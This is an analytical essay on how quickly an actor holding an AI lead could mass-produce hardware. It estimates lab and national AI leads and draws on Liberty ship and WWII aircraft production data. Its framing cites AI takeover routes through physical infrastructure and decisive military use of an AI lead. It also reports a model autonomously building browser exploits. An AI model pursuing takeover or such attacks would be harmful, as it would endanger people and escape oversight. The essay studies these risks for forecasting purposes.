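# How fast an AI-enabled actor could build hardware at scale

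## Why production time matters, and how to measure it

Production time is the time between deciding to acquire a large number of machines and having them. It matters for AI because a lead in AI is a lead in software, and software can be copied far faster than machines can be built. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a developer that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, while the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of them.

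Suppose a company or government has the best AI and expects its rivals to match it within months. That interval is its AI lead. If it wants to do something decisive, such as winning a war or making itself too strong to attack, it has reason to act before the lead ends, or at least to get so far ahead by then that it matters little if rivals catch up in software. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on whether the act requires anything physical.

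### Acts that need new hardware and acts that do not

Some acts need only computers, and breaking into other people's computers is the clearest case. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each cost about $1,000 and took no human input. Nobody had to manufacture anything, and copying an attack costs almost nothing. Using AI to speed up AI research or to persuade people is similar. In these cases production time is close to zero, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI lead.

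Other acts need many machines. Writers on the subject mostly discuss drones and other weapons, robots for manual work, the factories to make both, AI chips, and the power plants to run it all. Forethought worries that a nation ahead in AI and robotics could turn a fast build-up into a decisive economic and military advantage, and the note adds that many routes to AI takeover run through new physical infrastructure. In between are cases where an actor rents existing factories, or seizes control of other people's machines through their software, and so needs little new hardware of its own.

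How much hardware would be enough depends on what rivals already own. A million drones might overwhelm a country that has few drones but make little difference against one that has ten million. How stocks are divided among rivals also varies greatly by type of machine. The United States is far ahead in AI chips, with 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022, against about 10% for China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That lead may not extend to industry as a whole. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance.

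### How long an AI lead lasts

Measuring a lead in months requires a scale for comparing models and a rule for turning scores into dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, a continuous scale covering old and new models, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). For each open-weight model, meaning one whose internal numbers anyone can download, he found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score.

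On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

The newest estimate of the gap between the United States and China is about three months, which is probably too low. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on an index that combines many tests into one score. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of another) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.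 However, Raschka's comparison leaves out Chinese models with closed weights, and including them might shorten the gap. He also warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can, on purpose or not, tune a model to questions they have seen. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026 to base 60% of it on private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12.

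For acts that need only computers, the relevant gap is in hacking skill, which is wider than the gap in general ability. Barry found a gap of 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; the best open-weight model on his measure was the Chinese GLM-5.3. In July 2026 British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Raschka calculated that the same model was only 95 days behind in general ability at its release.

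The top laboratories hold shorter and much less stable leads over one another. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has measured the frontier rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate a five-point lead would have lasted about four months, but OpenAI caught up in less than three weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's next model beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, and *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) shows the two companies level at 174 on 26 November.

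Google was somewhat further back. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 on 23 October. That is eight points below the November high, a gap that has meant about four months in 2026, judging by the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models. At the older trend of 14 points a year it would be seven months, so the frontier has evidently been moving faster. *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association, summarises a market study that counted 13 changes at the top of one coding leaderboard in 22 months. The association has an interest in showing that its industry is competitive, but the count fits the other evidence.

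The yardstick for any production time is therefore the leader's lead, which is roughly three to nine months between the two countries and a few weeks to four months between the leading laboratories. These figures don't measure the gap in capability, which could be large even with a three-month lead if AI progress is fast enough.

### The terms

A scale-up, or ramp, is the rise in production from few or no units to a large volume. It has two parts, which behave differently.

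The *start-up delay* is the time from the decision to build new capacity until that capacity delivers its first usable output. It covers design, permits, construction, tooling and hiring.

The *doubling time* is how long yearly output, or a stock of machines, takes to double. Another measure of the same growth is the *annual multiplier*, this year's output divided by last year's. With steady growth and a doubling time of T months, the annual multiplier is 2^(12/T). For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months, which is an annual multiplier of about 2.5. In 2023 the multiplier was roughly 6, a doubling time of less than five months.

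A *learning curve* is the fall in labour or cost per unit with each doubling of all the units made so far. The usual form is

labour per unit = a × n^(−b)

where n is the unit's place in the whole series, counting from the first one ever made, a is the labour that the first unit took, and b sets how steeply labour falls. Doubling n multiplies the labour by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. For a fall of 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512, and the 1,024th, ten doublings on, about 107. The doublings get further and further apart, though. A plant that has made eight units earns its next 20% with eight more, and a plant that has made a million needs another million.

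A 20% fall in cost each time production doubles is a reasonable middling value. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve cost. The estimate for the economy as a whole was three, or about 20% per doubling. Hardware industries took between 1 and 2.5 doublings (a fall of 50% to 24% each time), and the slowest chemical and energy technologies took ten (about 7%).

If learning cuts labour per unit by 20% each time the total ever made doubles, the same workforce can make 25% more after each doubling. The total has to double about three times for learning alone to double the rate of production. Any faster growth has to come from more people, more machines or more factories.

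*Capital deepening* means an increase in machinery and equipment per worker, which raises output per worker without any learning. If a hundred workers who make 100 units a week get better machine tools, they may make 130 with no added practice. Hours per unit would then fall by 23%, which is hard to distinguish from learning in the plant's records. An analyst who fits a learning curve to a plant that was re-equipping at the same time will attribute the machines' effect to practice. The difference matters for forecasting because workers gain practice just by producing, while the machines have to come from another factory, which has its own start-up delay.

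### A working formula

Put together, the delay and the doubling time give a rough estimate of how long a scale-up takes:

time = start-up delay + doubling time × log2(target rate ÷ starting rate)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the two rates. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units a year is a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings. With a start-up delay of nine months and a doubling time of six months, that takes 9 + 60 = 69 months, or 5.75 years. With three-month doublings, it takes 39 months, or 3.25 years. The table adds some slower cases. Its last column shows the growth that a seven-month AI lead would allow if there were no start-up delay.

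| Doubling time | Annual multiplier | From 1,000 to 1,000,000 a year, with a 9-month delay | Growth in 7 months, with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16× | 3.25 years | 5× |
| 6 months | 4× | 5.75 years | 2.2× |
| 12 months | 2× | 10.75 years | 1.5× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 20.75 years | 1.2× |

Over ten doublings the delay hardly matters, because removing it would save only nine months out of several years. It matters more for an actor that already makes 500,000 units a year and wants to make a million, since the nine-month delay is longer than the single six-month doubling the actor needs. If the actor's AI lead is only seven months, new capacity produces nothing before the lead ends, however fast it could grow afterwards, so the actor has to rely on existing factories.

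The effort still has some value, because a rival that catches up in AI must still build its own hardware. Suppose both sides begin with equal capacity and face the same delay and doubling time, but one starts seven months later. As long as both keep growing, the leader's output stays ahead by the factor in the last column, which is 5 for a doubling time of three months but only 1.5 for a doubling time of one year. A rival with five times the leader's industrial base would cancel even the fivefold advantage.

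The formula makes two simplifications. First, it gives the time to reach a *rate* of production, not the time to build a given number of machines. With six-month doublings, an actor whose output has just reached a million a year has built about 720,000 units in total and will build its millionth about three months later. Second, the formula counts the start-up delay only once. This is reasonable if the actor orders later factories far enough ahead that they open one after another. But if each round of expansion has to wait for the output of the last, as when robots build the factories that build more robots, the delay recurs in every round and limits how short the doubling time can be.

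### What a past case can show

Past production drives are a natural source of plausible values for the delay and the doubling time, because they can show that a given pace is possible. If an industry once doubled its output every six months for three years, then nothing inherent to factories, workers or suppliers prevents that pace, and anyone who calls it absurd has to explain what is different now.

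Past scale-ups can't establish how fast the next one could go. Every scale-up is limited by its bottleneck, the input or step in shortest supply, which changes with the product. A past shortage of steel plate is little guide to a product that depends on fine gears or advanced chips. The fastest past scale-up isn't an upper limit either, because nobody running it had AI to help. Slow peacetime growth is even weaker evidence of a limit, because it may only reflect what customers ordered. Only a demand shock, a sudden, large and lasting rise in what buyers want, reveals how fast an industry can expand production.

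The difficulty of achieving a given growth rate also depends on the starting volume. Going from ten units a year to a thousand within a year is an annual multiplier of 100, and a single workshop might manage it by adding a building. Going from one million to a hundred million in the same time is the same multiplier, but it could mean taking over a large share of the world's supply of some material or part. The later doublings are more relevant for an actor that needs hardware in quantity.

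## Liberty ships, 1941 to 1945

Liberty ships were simple steam-powered cargo ships that the United States built during the Second World War to supply its allies and its own forces. American yards delivered about 2,700 of them, counting tankers and other variants. No one had ever built so many ships to a single design (Thompson 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Many of the yards did not exist when the government placed the first orders, so the programme shows both how long it took to start a large plant from nothing and how fast output grew afterwards. It is also one of the most cited examples of a learning curve, although economists disagree about how much the shipbuilders learned.

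### From the first orders to the peak

In 1937 only ten American shipyards could build ocean-going vessels, according to the US Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). The commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipping, planned to build 50 ships a year. As war approached, it doubled the planned rate twice, but ships of its standard designs took too long to build. In 1940 Britain ordered 60 cargo ships from American yards, to an old design from Sunderland, England. MarineLink, a shipping news site, traces the Liberty ship to that order. The US government announced plans for 200 emergency ships in January 1941, and Congress paid for 200 more in March. By the end of 1941 the country had 40 yards that could build ocean-going vessels.

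A shipyard's output depends on how many slipways (the sloping berths where hulls are assembled) it has and how long each hull occupies one. Traditional builders assembled most of the hull on the slipway, riveting plate to plate. In the Liberty yards, steel came in on the inland side and passed through a large area where workers welded it into sections. There, they could turn a plate to suit the welder or an automatic welding machine. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull for final assembly. After the launch, the ship moved to a dock for painting, wiring and fitting out, and the yard usually laid another keel on the empty slipway within a day.

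Faster ships needed steam turbines, and the commission was short of turbine factories until the beginning of 1944. The Liberty ship avoided this shortage by using an old-fashioned piston engine, which limited its speed to about 11 knots.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Roosevelt raised the targets several times, eventually to 24 million deadweight tons (the weight the ships can carry) for 1942 and 1943 together. That was about 21 times the tonnage the yards had delivered in 1941. The yards delivered 27.4 million tons over the two years. The table uses the commission's figures, which count Liberty tankers and other variants among the other vessels.

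| Year | Standard Liberty ships | Other vessels | Total deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | 101 | 1.2 million |
| 1942 | 542 | 218 | 8.1 million |
| 1943 | 1,232 | 717 | 19.3 million |
| 1944 | 727 | 1,059 | 16.3 million |
| 1945, to June | 84 | 613 | 7.0 million |

Total tonnage grew sevenfold in 1942, a doubling time of about four months, and 2.4-fold in 1943, a doubling time of about ten months. The average doubling time over the two years was about six months. Liberty ship deliveries grew 2.3-fold in 1943. Their rise from 2 in 1941 to 542 in 1942 isn't a useful growth rate, because the new yards were still being built for much of 1941.

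The drop in 1944 was deliberate. The commission placed its last Liberty contracts in April 1944 and switched the yards to military transports and faster cargo ships called Victory ships. Both carry less for their size than Liberty ships. Output measured by the weight of the empty ships was higher in 1944 than in 1943.

Steel replaced shipyards as the limit on the programme about 18 months after the first emergency orders. In the spring of 1942 the programme was behind schedule because the yards were slow. By late June, when Roosevelt asked for another 3.4 million tons of ships in 1943, there wasn't enough steel to build them, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), a post on a naval history blog. The commission had more slipways than it could supply with steel, and in July it cancelled the most ambitious yard, where the boat-builder Andrew Higgins had been preparing to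 build Liberty ships on four moving assembly lines in New Orleans. The yard was projected to build 195 ships in 1943, but the commission thought the scheme had only an even chance of working as promised.

Shipbuilding employment also grew, from 63,000 workers in January 1935 to 1,722,000 in December 1943, including those who built warships (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1944). The commission's own yards employed 702,000 at their peak.

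### One yard from bare ground

The best-documented yard is the California Shipbuilding Corporation's, known as Calship, on Terminal Island in Los Angeles. Construction began on 10 January 1941. Workers laid the first keel on 24 May, while much of the yard was still unfinished, and delivered the first ship on 27 February 1942. The start-up delay was therefore 413 days, or nearly 14 months, not counting any planning before construction. Thompson gives the first ship's building time as 273 days, but his keel and delivery dates are 279 days apart.

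The next few ships were no quicker. Shipbuilding History's ship-by-ship list, *California Shipbuilding*, gives 271 to 275 days for each of the fifth to eighth ships, but 220 days for the tenth.

Calship was fairly typical. Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, the commission's vice-chairman, told Congress in August 1942 that, in the commission's experience, a new yard needed about a year to reach real production. The first two Liberty ships built anywhere also arrived about a year after the government announced the programme. If one country's AI lead over another lasts three to nine months, an actor that started building a yard like Calship on the first day of its lead would have at most some unfinished hulls by the end.

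An actor whose yards were already running could have built more in the same time. Across all the Liberty yards, the average building time fell from 122 days in June 1942 to 55 days in December, and to 39 days a year later. Some of the first drop came from yards that were just opening in June, so it overstates what an established yard could have gained in six months. It still suggests that an established yard can speed up considerably before a new yard delivers its first ship.

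Calship greatly reduced the labour needed to build a ship, from 1.73 million hours for its first to 406,000 for the *Finley Peter Dunne*, delivered on 30 June 1943. That ship took 31 days to build, and both figures were records for the yard. Progress then stopped or slightly reversed, and the yard's last Liberty ship, in May 1944, took 475,000 hours and 48 days. Between the first ship and the last, labour hours fell by 73%, but cost fell by only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million.

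The other large yards followed a similar path. The table compares the four largest, using Thompson's figures with one correction. His working paper gives 284 Liberty ships for Bethlehem-Fairfield, in Baltimore, but his later article gives 384. The table uses 384 because the working paper also ranks Calship third among the producers, which is consistent only with the higher number.

| | Calship | Richmond No. 2 | Bethlehem-Fairfield | Oregon |
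|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | 336 | 351 | 384 | 330 |
| Slipways at peak | 16 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Hours, first ship | 1,735,000 | 1,164,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,058,000 |
| Hours, last ship | 475,000 | 352,000 | 465,000 | 530,000 |
| Hours, record | 406,000 | 302,000 | 412,000 | 294,000 |
| Days, first ship | 273 | 159 | 244 | 253 |
| Days, last ship | 48 | 27 | 40 | 25 |
| Days, record | 31 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

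Calship's gain looks the largest partly because its first ship took about 50% more labour than the first ships at the other yards. Its best ship took about as much labour as Bethlehem-Fairfield's best. Oregon's best ship took the least labour of any at the four yards, but its last ship took 80% more than its best.

The seven-day ship at Richmond is the programme's most famous building time, but it is a poor basis for forecasting. Thompson calls it a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. Building time starts only when the keel is laid, so a yard can make it very short for one ship by preparing as much as possible beforehand and giving that ship priority over the others. At seven days per ship on all 12 slipways, Richmond would have delivered more than 600 ships a year, but it delivered 351 Liberty ships in the whole war.

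### How much was learning?

Liberty ships are known in economics for the fall in labour per ship. Across the programme, hours per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%, a little more than one doubling in three years. Total tonnage doubled about four times between 1941 and 1943, so most of the growth came from more yards and more workers, whatever explains the rise in productivity.

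Allen Searle, writing in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 1945, calculated that labour hours per ship fell by between 12% and 24% each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had ever built. That range includes the 20% that served as a middling learning rate in the formula given earlier. The economist Rapping, writing in 1965, tried to separate learning from the effects of more labour, more slipways and the passage of time. He thought the yards were a good place to look for it because both the workers and the managers were new to shipbuilding. Using data from 15 yards, he estimated an equation of this form:

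monthly output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here W is the number of slipways in use, L the hours worked, Y the yard's total output so far and t the date. A is a constant, and λ measures any steady improvement over time that is unrelated to the yard's own experience. The exponent γ measures learning. Its average over six versions of the equation was 0.23, so doubling a yard's experience multiplied its output by 2^0.23, an increase of about 17%, with the same labour and slipways. The lowest and highest estimates, 0.11 and 0.34, imply increases of 8% and 27%. (Thompson's working paper gives the range as 11% to 34%, but those figures are the exponents wrongly written as percentages.) The date had no significant effect. This looked like strong evidence that the gains came from practice, and Robert Lucas, a leading growth economist, later called the Liberty ships the best evidence he knew of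 on how productivity changes on the job.

The weak point in Rapping's equation is W. The number of slipways at a yard barely changed once the yard was open, so the equation treats equipment as nearly constant. Thompson checked the commission's spending records for Calship in the National Archives and found that equipment had grown a great deal. The first two authorisations, $9.1 million for 14 slipways and the buildings to serve them, were a third of the eventual total. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, the commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding equipment. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million, largely for stronger cranes that could lift bigger sections. Yards with higher productivity also had more crane capacity, with 41 tons per slipway at four yards above the average and 27 tons at three yards below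 it.

This is capital deepening, and at Calship it happened as the yard gained experience. The correlation between the logarithms of total investment and total output was 0.91. When Thompson estimated Rapping's equation for that yard alone, the exponent on experience was 0.30. When he replaced experience with investment, the exponent was 0.34, so either variable could stand in for the other in the equation.

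Some of the equipment was probably a result of learning, because managers found out by building ships which cranes and welding machines they needed. Thompson, however, attributes the spending to new orders. On 16 January 1942 Calship won a contract for 109 ships, and the commission approved the new welding equipment the same day. The contract for 60 more ships and the approval for the stronger cranes were both dated 16 June. New orders explain the timing well, but they don't explain how the managers knew what to buy. Vickery told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he went from yard to yard describing what others did better, so some yards probably got equipment based on what other yards had learned.

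A second problem is that yards started building the earliest ships before their cranes and prefabrication areas were ready, so workers had to do much of the assembly on the slipway, by slower methods. At South Portland, in Maine, only three of seven planned cranes were working in January 1942, more than three months after the first keel was laid, and workers were building two of the four ships there largely by hand welding. At Calship, building time fell abruptly from 157 days for the 20th ship to 119 for the 21st, begun two weeks later. Thompson infers that this was roughly when all the slipways got normal access to the prefabrication plant. He attributes the entire 45% fall in hours over the first 20 ships to the completion of the yard.

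For the remaining ships he estimated how hours per ship varied with the equipment in use and the number of hours that everyone at the yard worked that month:

ln(hours per ship) = β0 + β1 × ln(capital) + β2 × ln(employment)

In Thompson's preferred version, 1% more capital cut the hours per ship by about 1.6% (β1 = −1.62), and 1% more employment raised them by about 0.6% (β2 = 0.61). By the end of the programme, investment accounted for a 70% reduction in hours per ship, partly offset by a 30% increase from higher employment. On average, about 5% of the reduction remained unexplained. Thompson concludes that this leaves nothing for learning to explain.

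That conclusion is too strong, because the method more or less assumes it. His capital series rested on rough guesses, such as a steady $1 million of construction a month, so he used a standard correction for measurement error. It replaced each capital figure with the value predicted from the date and the yard's total output so far, which is the measure of experience. This is valid only if experience affects hours solely through equipment, which is the point in dispute. His simpler estimate, without the correction, still gives capital a large effect (−1.26), but that equation leaves out experience too. Because capital and experience have a correlation of 0.91, the estimate for capital would include the effect of any learning, just as Rapping's estimate for experience included the effect of capital.

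The published version, Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), is more cautious. It claims that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to the new data on capital, and that the yards achieved part of their productivity at the expense of quality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarize it as showing that earlier work had largely overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from capital. This reading leaves some room for learning and is the more defensible one.

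Lafond and colleagues used much more data, including 152 monthly series on labour productivity in wartime ships, aircraft and vehicles, and unit costs for more than 500 military products. In peacetime, output usually grows steadily, so experience and time increase together and nobody can separate their effects. Wartime orders rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, which makes the separation possible. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the particular product and half to a general trend over time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, reports similar proportions. The result shows that a demand shock can bring costs down, but it doesn't settle the argument about the Liberty ships, because "experience" here includes anything that tends to grow with a product's total output, such as the cranes at Calship.

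*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944, despite the gains in shipbuilding. A rushed expansion can make one standard product much cheaper while industry as a whole becomes less efficient.

### Cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943 the new T2 tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in calm water. Thompson's working paper calls it a Liberty tanker, but the T2 was a different class. The Liberty ships had the same problem on a larger scale. By June 1946, 103 of them had suffered at least one fracture serious enough to sink or endanger the ship, and another 291 had suffered lesser ones, together about 15% of the fleet.

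Haste was part of the cause. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated the safety inspections, told inspectors and yards that early completion mattered more than full durability. Some yards paid bonuses for fast welding, and a few welders filled joints with loose pieces of metal and welded over the top, which was quick but left the joints weak. Automatic welding machines, which came into wider use late in 1942, also produced defective joints.

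Of the 306 standard Liberty ships built at Calship, 63 eventually fractured, 19 of them seriously. Thompson found that ships built with less labour were more likely to fracture, after allowing for years of service, the date the keel was laid and a set of design changes that became compulsory by May 1943. For a ship begun before those changes, with two and a half years of service, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the estimated chance of a fracture from near zero to almost a third. For a ship begun after the changes and built with 350,000 hours of labour, the chance was about one in ten. The test can't distinguish the effect of careless work from that of automatic welding, because the ships that took the least labour often had the most automatic welding.

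The loss from fractures was small compared with the gain. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture meant two months of lost service and 150,000 hours of repairs, and a lesser one meant one month and 50,000 hours. On those assumptions, the expected loss never exceeded 3% of the labour in the first ship. He guessed these figures, but even much higher ones would not change the result. Redesign also fixed the worst of the problem within months. Until the second half of 1942, submarines were sinking ships faster than the yards could replace them, so accepting some cracked hulls was probably the right decision.

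### Using the case in a forecast

The speed-up depends heavily on which ship is used as the baseline. From the first ship to the last, Calship cut labour per ship by a factor of 3.7. If labour per ship fell by 45% over the first 20 ships, to about 950,000 hours, then Calship only halved it over the next 316, once the yard was finished. A forecaster who uses the first ship as the baseline therefore counts the gains from completing the yard as improvements in shipbuilding.

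The learning rate hardly changes when the early ships are left out. It is about 14% per doubling of total output over the whole run and about 16% from the 21st ship onwards, because four doublings remained after the early ships. A learning curve therefore still describes the finished yard quite well, but it doesn't show whether a new yard could make the same gains without the practice. If the gains came mostly from building hundreds of ships, a new yard would have to build hundreds too. But if cranes, welding machines and space for prefabrication produced most of them, a newcomer with enough money could install these at the outset and begin much nearer the bottom of the curve, provided that someone could supply the equipment. The Calship records suggest that equipment accounted for the larger part of the gains.

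Starting better equipped would save labour, but it wouldn't necessarily deliver the first ship sooner. Calship's early ships were slow and expensive to build because the yard laid their keels four and a half months after breaking ground, without waiting for its cranes. The 413 days already reflect this overlap between building the yard and building the ships. To beat that figure by much, an actor would have to build the yard faster or take over an existing one.

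## American military aircraft, 1938 to 1945

Warplanes were much harder to mass-produce than Liberty ships. A car of the period had about 5,000 parts, while a B-25 bomber had around 165,000, not counting its engines and instruments, according to Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024), an essay on the wartime expansion. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft in one place, largely by hand, and a pound of aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much as a pound of car. Designs also had to keep changing during the war to match the enemy's. New aircraft plants took longer than Calship to make their first deliveries, but total aircraft output then grew about as fast as shipping tonnage.

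### Output

American factories made about 325,000 aircraft during the war, by Potter's count. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces (AAF), gives a total of 299,293 military aircraft from July 1940 to August 1945. It counts about 30,000 gliders and civil aircraft separately, enough to explain the difference.

The table uses the chapter's figures. The weights are for airframes, meaning aircraft without their engines and equipment, and include spare parts.

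| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

Weight is a better measure of output than the number of aircraft, because production moved from small trainers to four-engined bombers and the average aircraft roughly tripled in weight. By weight, output doubled every six to seven months in 1941 and 1942, and every nine or ten months in 1943. The low growth figure for 1944 is weak evidence of what the industry could do, because the government cut its orders after monthly output peaked in March at 9,113 aircraft. According to Potter, output rose 70-fold by value and 64-fold by weight from 1939 to 1944, which means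 it doubled about every ten months on average.

Production was fast but fell short of Roosevelt's targets. After Pearl Harbor, he asked for 60,000 aircraft for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943. Factories delivered 80% of the 1942 target and 69% of the 1943 target.

The count also overstates how many aircraft the forces could fly. Some manufacturers met their delivery schedules by neglecting spare parts, which the army had also ordered too late. By the summer of 1941 the army was using about a fifth of its new aircraft for spare parts.

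### The head start

The growth of 1941 and 1942 depended on factories that foreign customers had begun paying for in 1938. That year Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for about $25 million, several times the company's annual revenue, and Lockheed quickly doubled its workforce. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, records that the industry's floor space grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million in January 1941. British and French orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the United States enlarged its own programme in June 1940.

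The chapter estimates that these orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year. This estimate is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation. If production had run a year later throughout, output in 1943 would have only matched the actual 1942 figure, which was less than half as large.

American orders started slowly. On 16 May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. In late June Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off the cost of new factories against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20, in case the emergency ended and left them with empty buildings. In the 100 days to 20 August, the government ordered only 343 combat aircraft. Congress gave way on both points in early October.

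None of the combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants that had already expanded supplied most of the aircraft in the first year of the war.

William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to organise arms production, forecast the pace rather well. He warned in 1940 that 50,000 aircraft would take two and a half years, and the yearly figures imply that the factories passed that total in about August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's call. The official schedules were much less accurate. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, also from the official history, 12,899 military aircraft were scheduled for the nine months to April 1941, but only 6,933 arrived.

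### From the first drawing to the 500th aircraft

Most American aircraft types in the war took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, according to Potter, and nearly all took more than a year after that to reach the 500th. The official history has dates for twelve combat types, and the table includes ten of them.

| Aircraft | Design began | First production aircraft | 500th aircraft | Months from first to 500th |
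|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-39 fighter | June 1936 | Sept 1940 | Oct 1941 | 13 |
| P-40 fighter | March 1937 | May 1940 | Nov 1940 | 6 |
| P-38 fighter | June 1937 | Sept 1940 | April 1942 | 19 |
| B-25 bomber | Feb 1938 | Feb 1941 | April 1942 | 14 |
| B-24 bomber | Sept 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 | 12 |
| B-26 bomber | June 1939 | Feb 1941 | July 1942 | 17 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | Aug 1941 | May 1942 | 9 |
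| B-29 bomber | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 | 12 |
| P-47 fighter | July 1940 | Dec 1941 | Dec 1942 | 12 |
| A-26 bomber | Jan 1941 | Sept 1943 | Nov 1944 | 14 |

These dates support Potter's first figure, since the median time from the start of design to the first production aircraft was just under three years. His second figure is slightly too high. The median time from the first aircraft to the 500th was about a year, and one fighter took only six months and another nine.

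The emergency shortened the whole process somewhat. Types begun before 1939 averaged four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, excluding the B-17, which waited years for a large order. Later types averaged three years. Because the process still took years, the AAF fought the entire war with aircraft that were in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, as *AAF Aircraft of World War II* records. Jets and other wartime inventions mostly came too late to matter.

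A plant had its own timetable, separate from that of the design. The official history gives average times for plants supplying the AAF, from the start of the work to full operation:

| Type of project | Months to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Existing plant changed over to another aircraft | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |
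| Existing aircraft plant expanded | 21 |

The new assembly plants delivered their first acceptable aircraft after 18 months on average, four months longer than Calship took to deliver its first ship. Plants that switched to a new type lost much less than 28 months of output, because they kept making the old type while they prepared. Still, every figure in the table is at least twice the nine months that one country's AI lead might last.

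The factory buildings went up quickly, some in as little as 30 days. Filling them with machinery, workers and a steady supply of parts took longer.

### The moving bottleneck

From 1940 to 1942 the scarcest things were factories and machine tools, such as lathes, presses and milling machines. Almost every major manufacturer at some point blamed its late deliveries on late machine tools. Martin's new bomber plant at Omaha should have had all its tools by 1 January 1942, but it had only half. Machinery and equipment made up 61% of spending on expansion under the Army Air Forces, and buildings made up 35%. The industry had most of the tools it needed by the end of 1942, and the country had a surplus by the middle of 1943.

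Aluminium became the main worry as the shortage of tools eased, although some manufacturers had run short of it from the start. Aluminium capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943. Besides enough metal overall, aircraft manufacturers needed it in particular forms, such as forgings, high-strength sheet and extrusions (long pieces made by pressing metal through a shaped opening), and a plant could run out of one form while another was plentiful. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, complained that the navy was still using aluminium for soda fountains and lockers. In March he reported that Ford could double its daily output of aircraft engines if it had enough of the metal.

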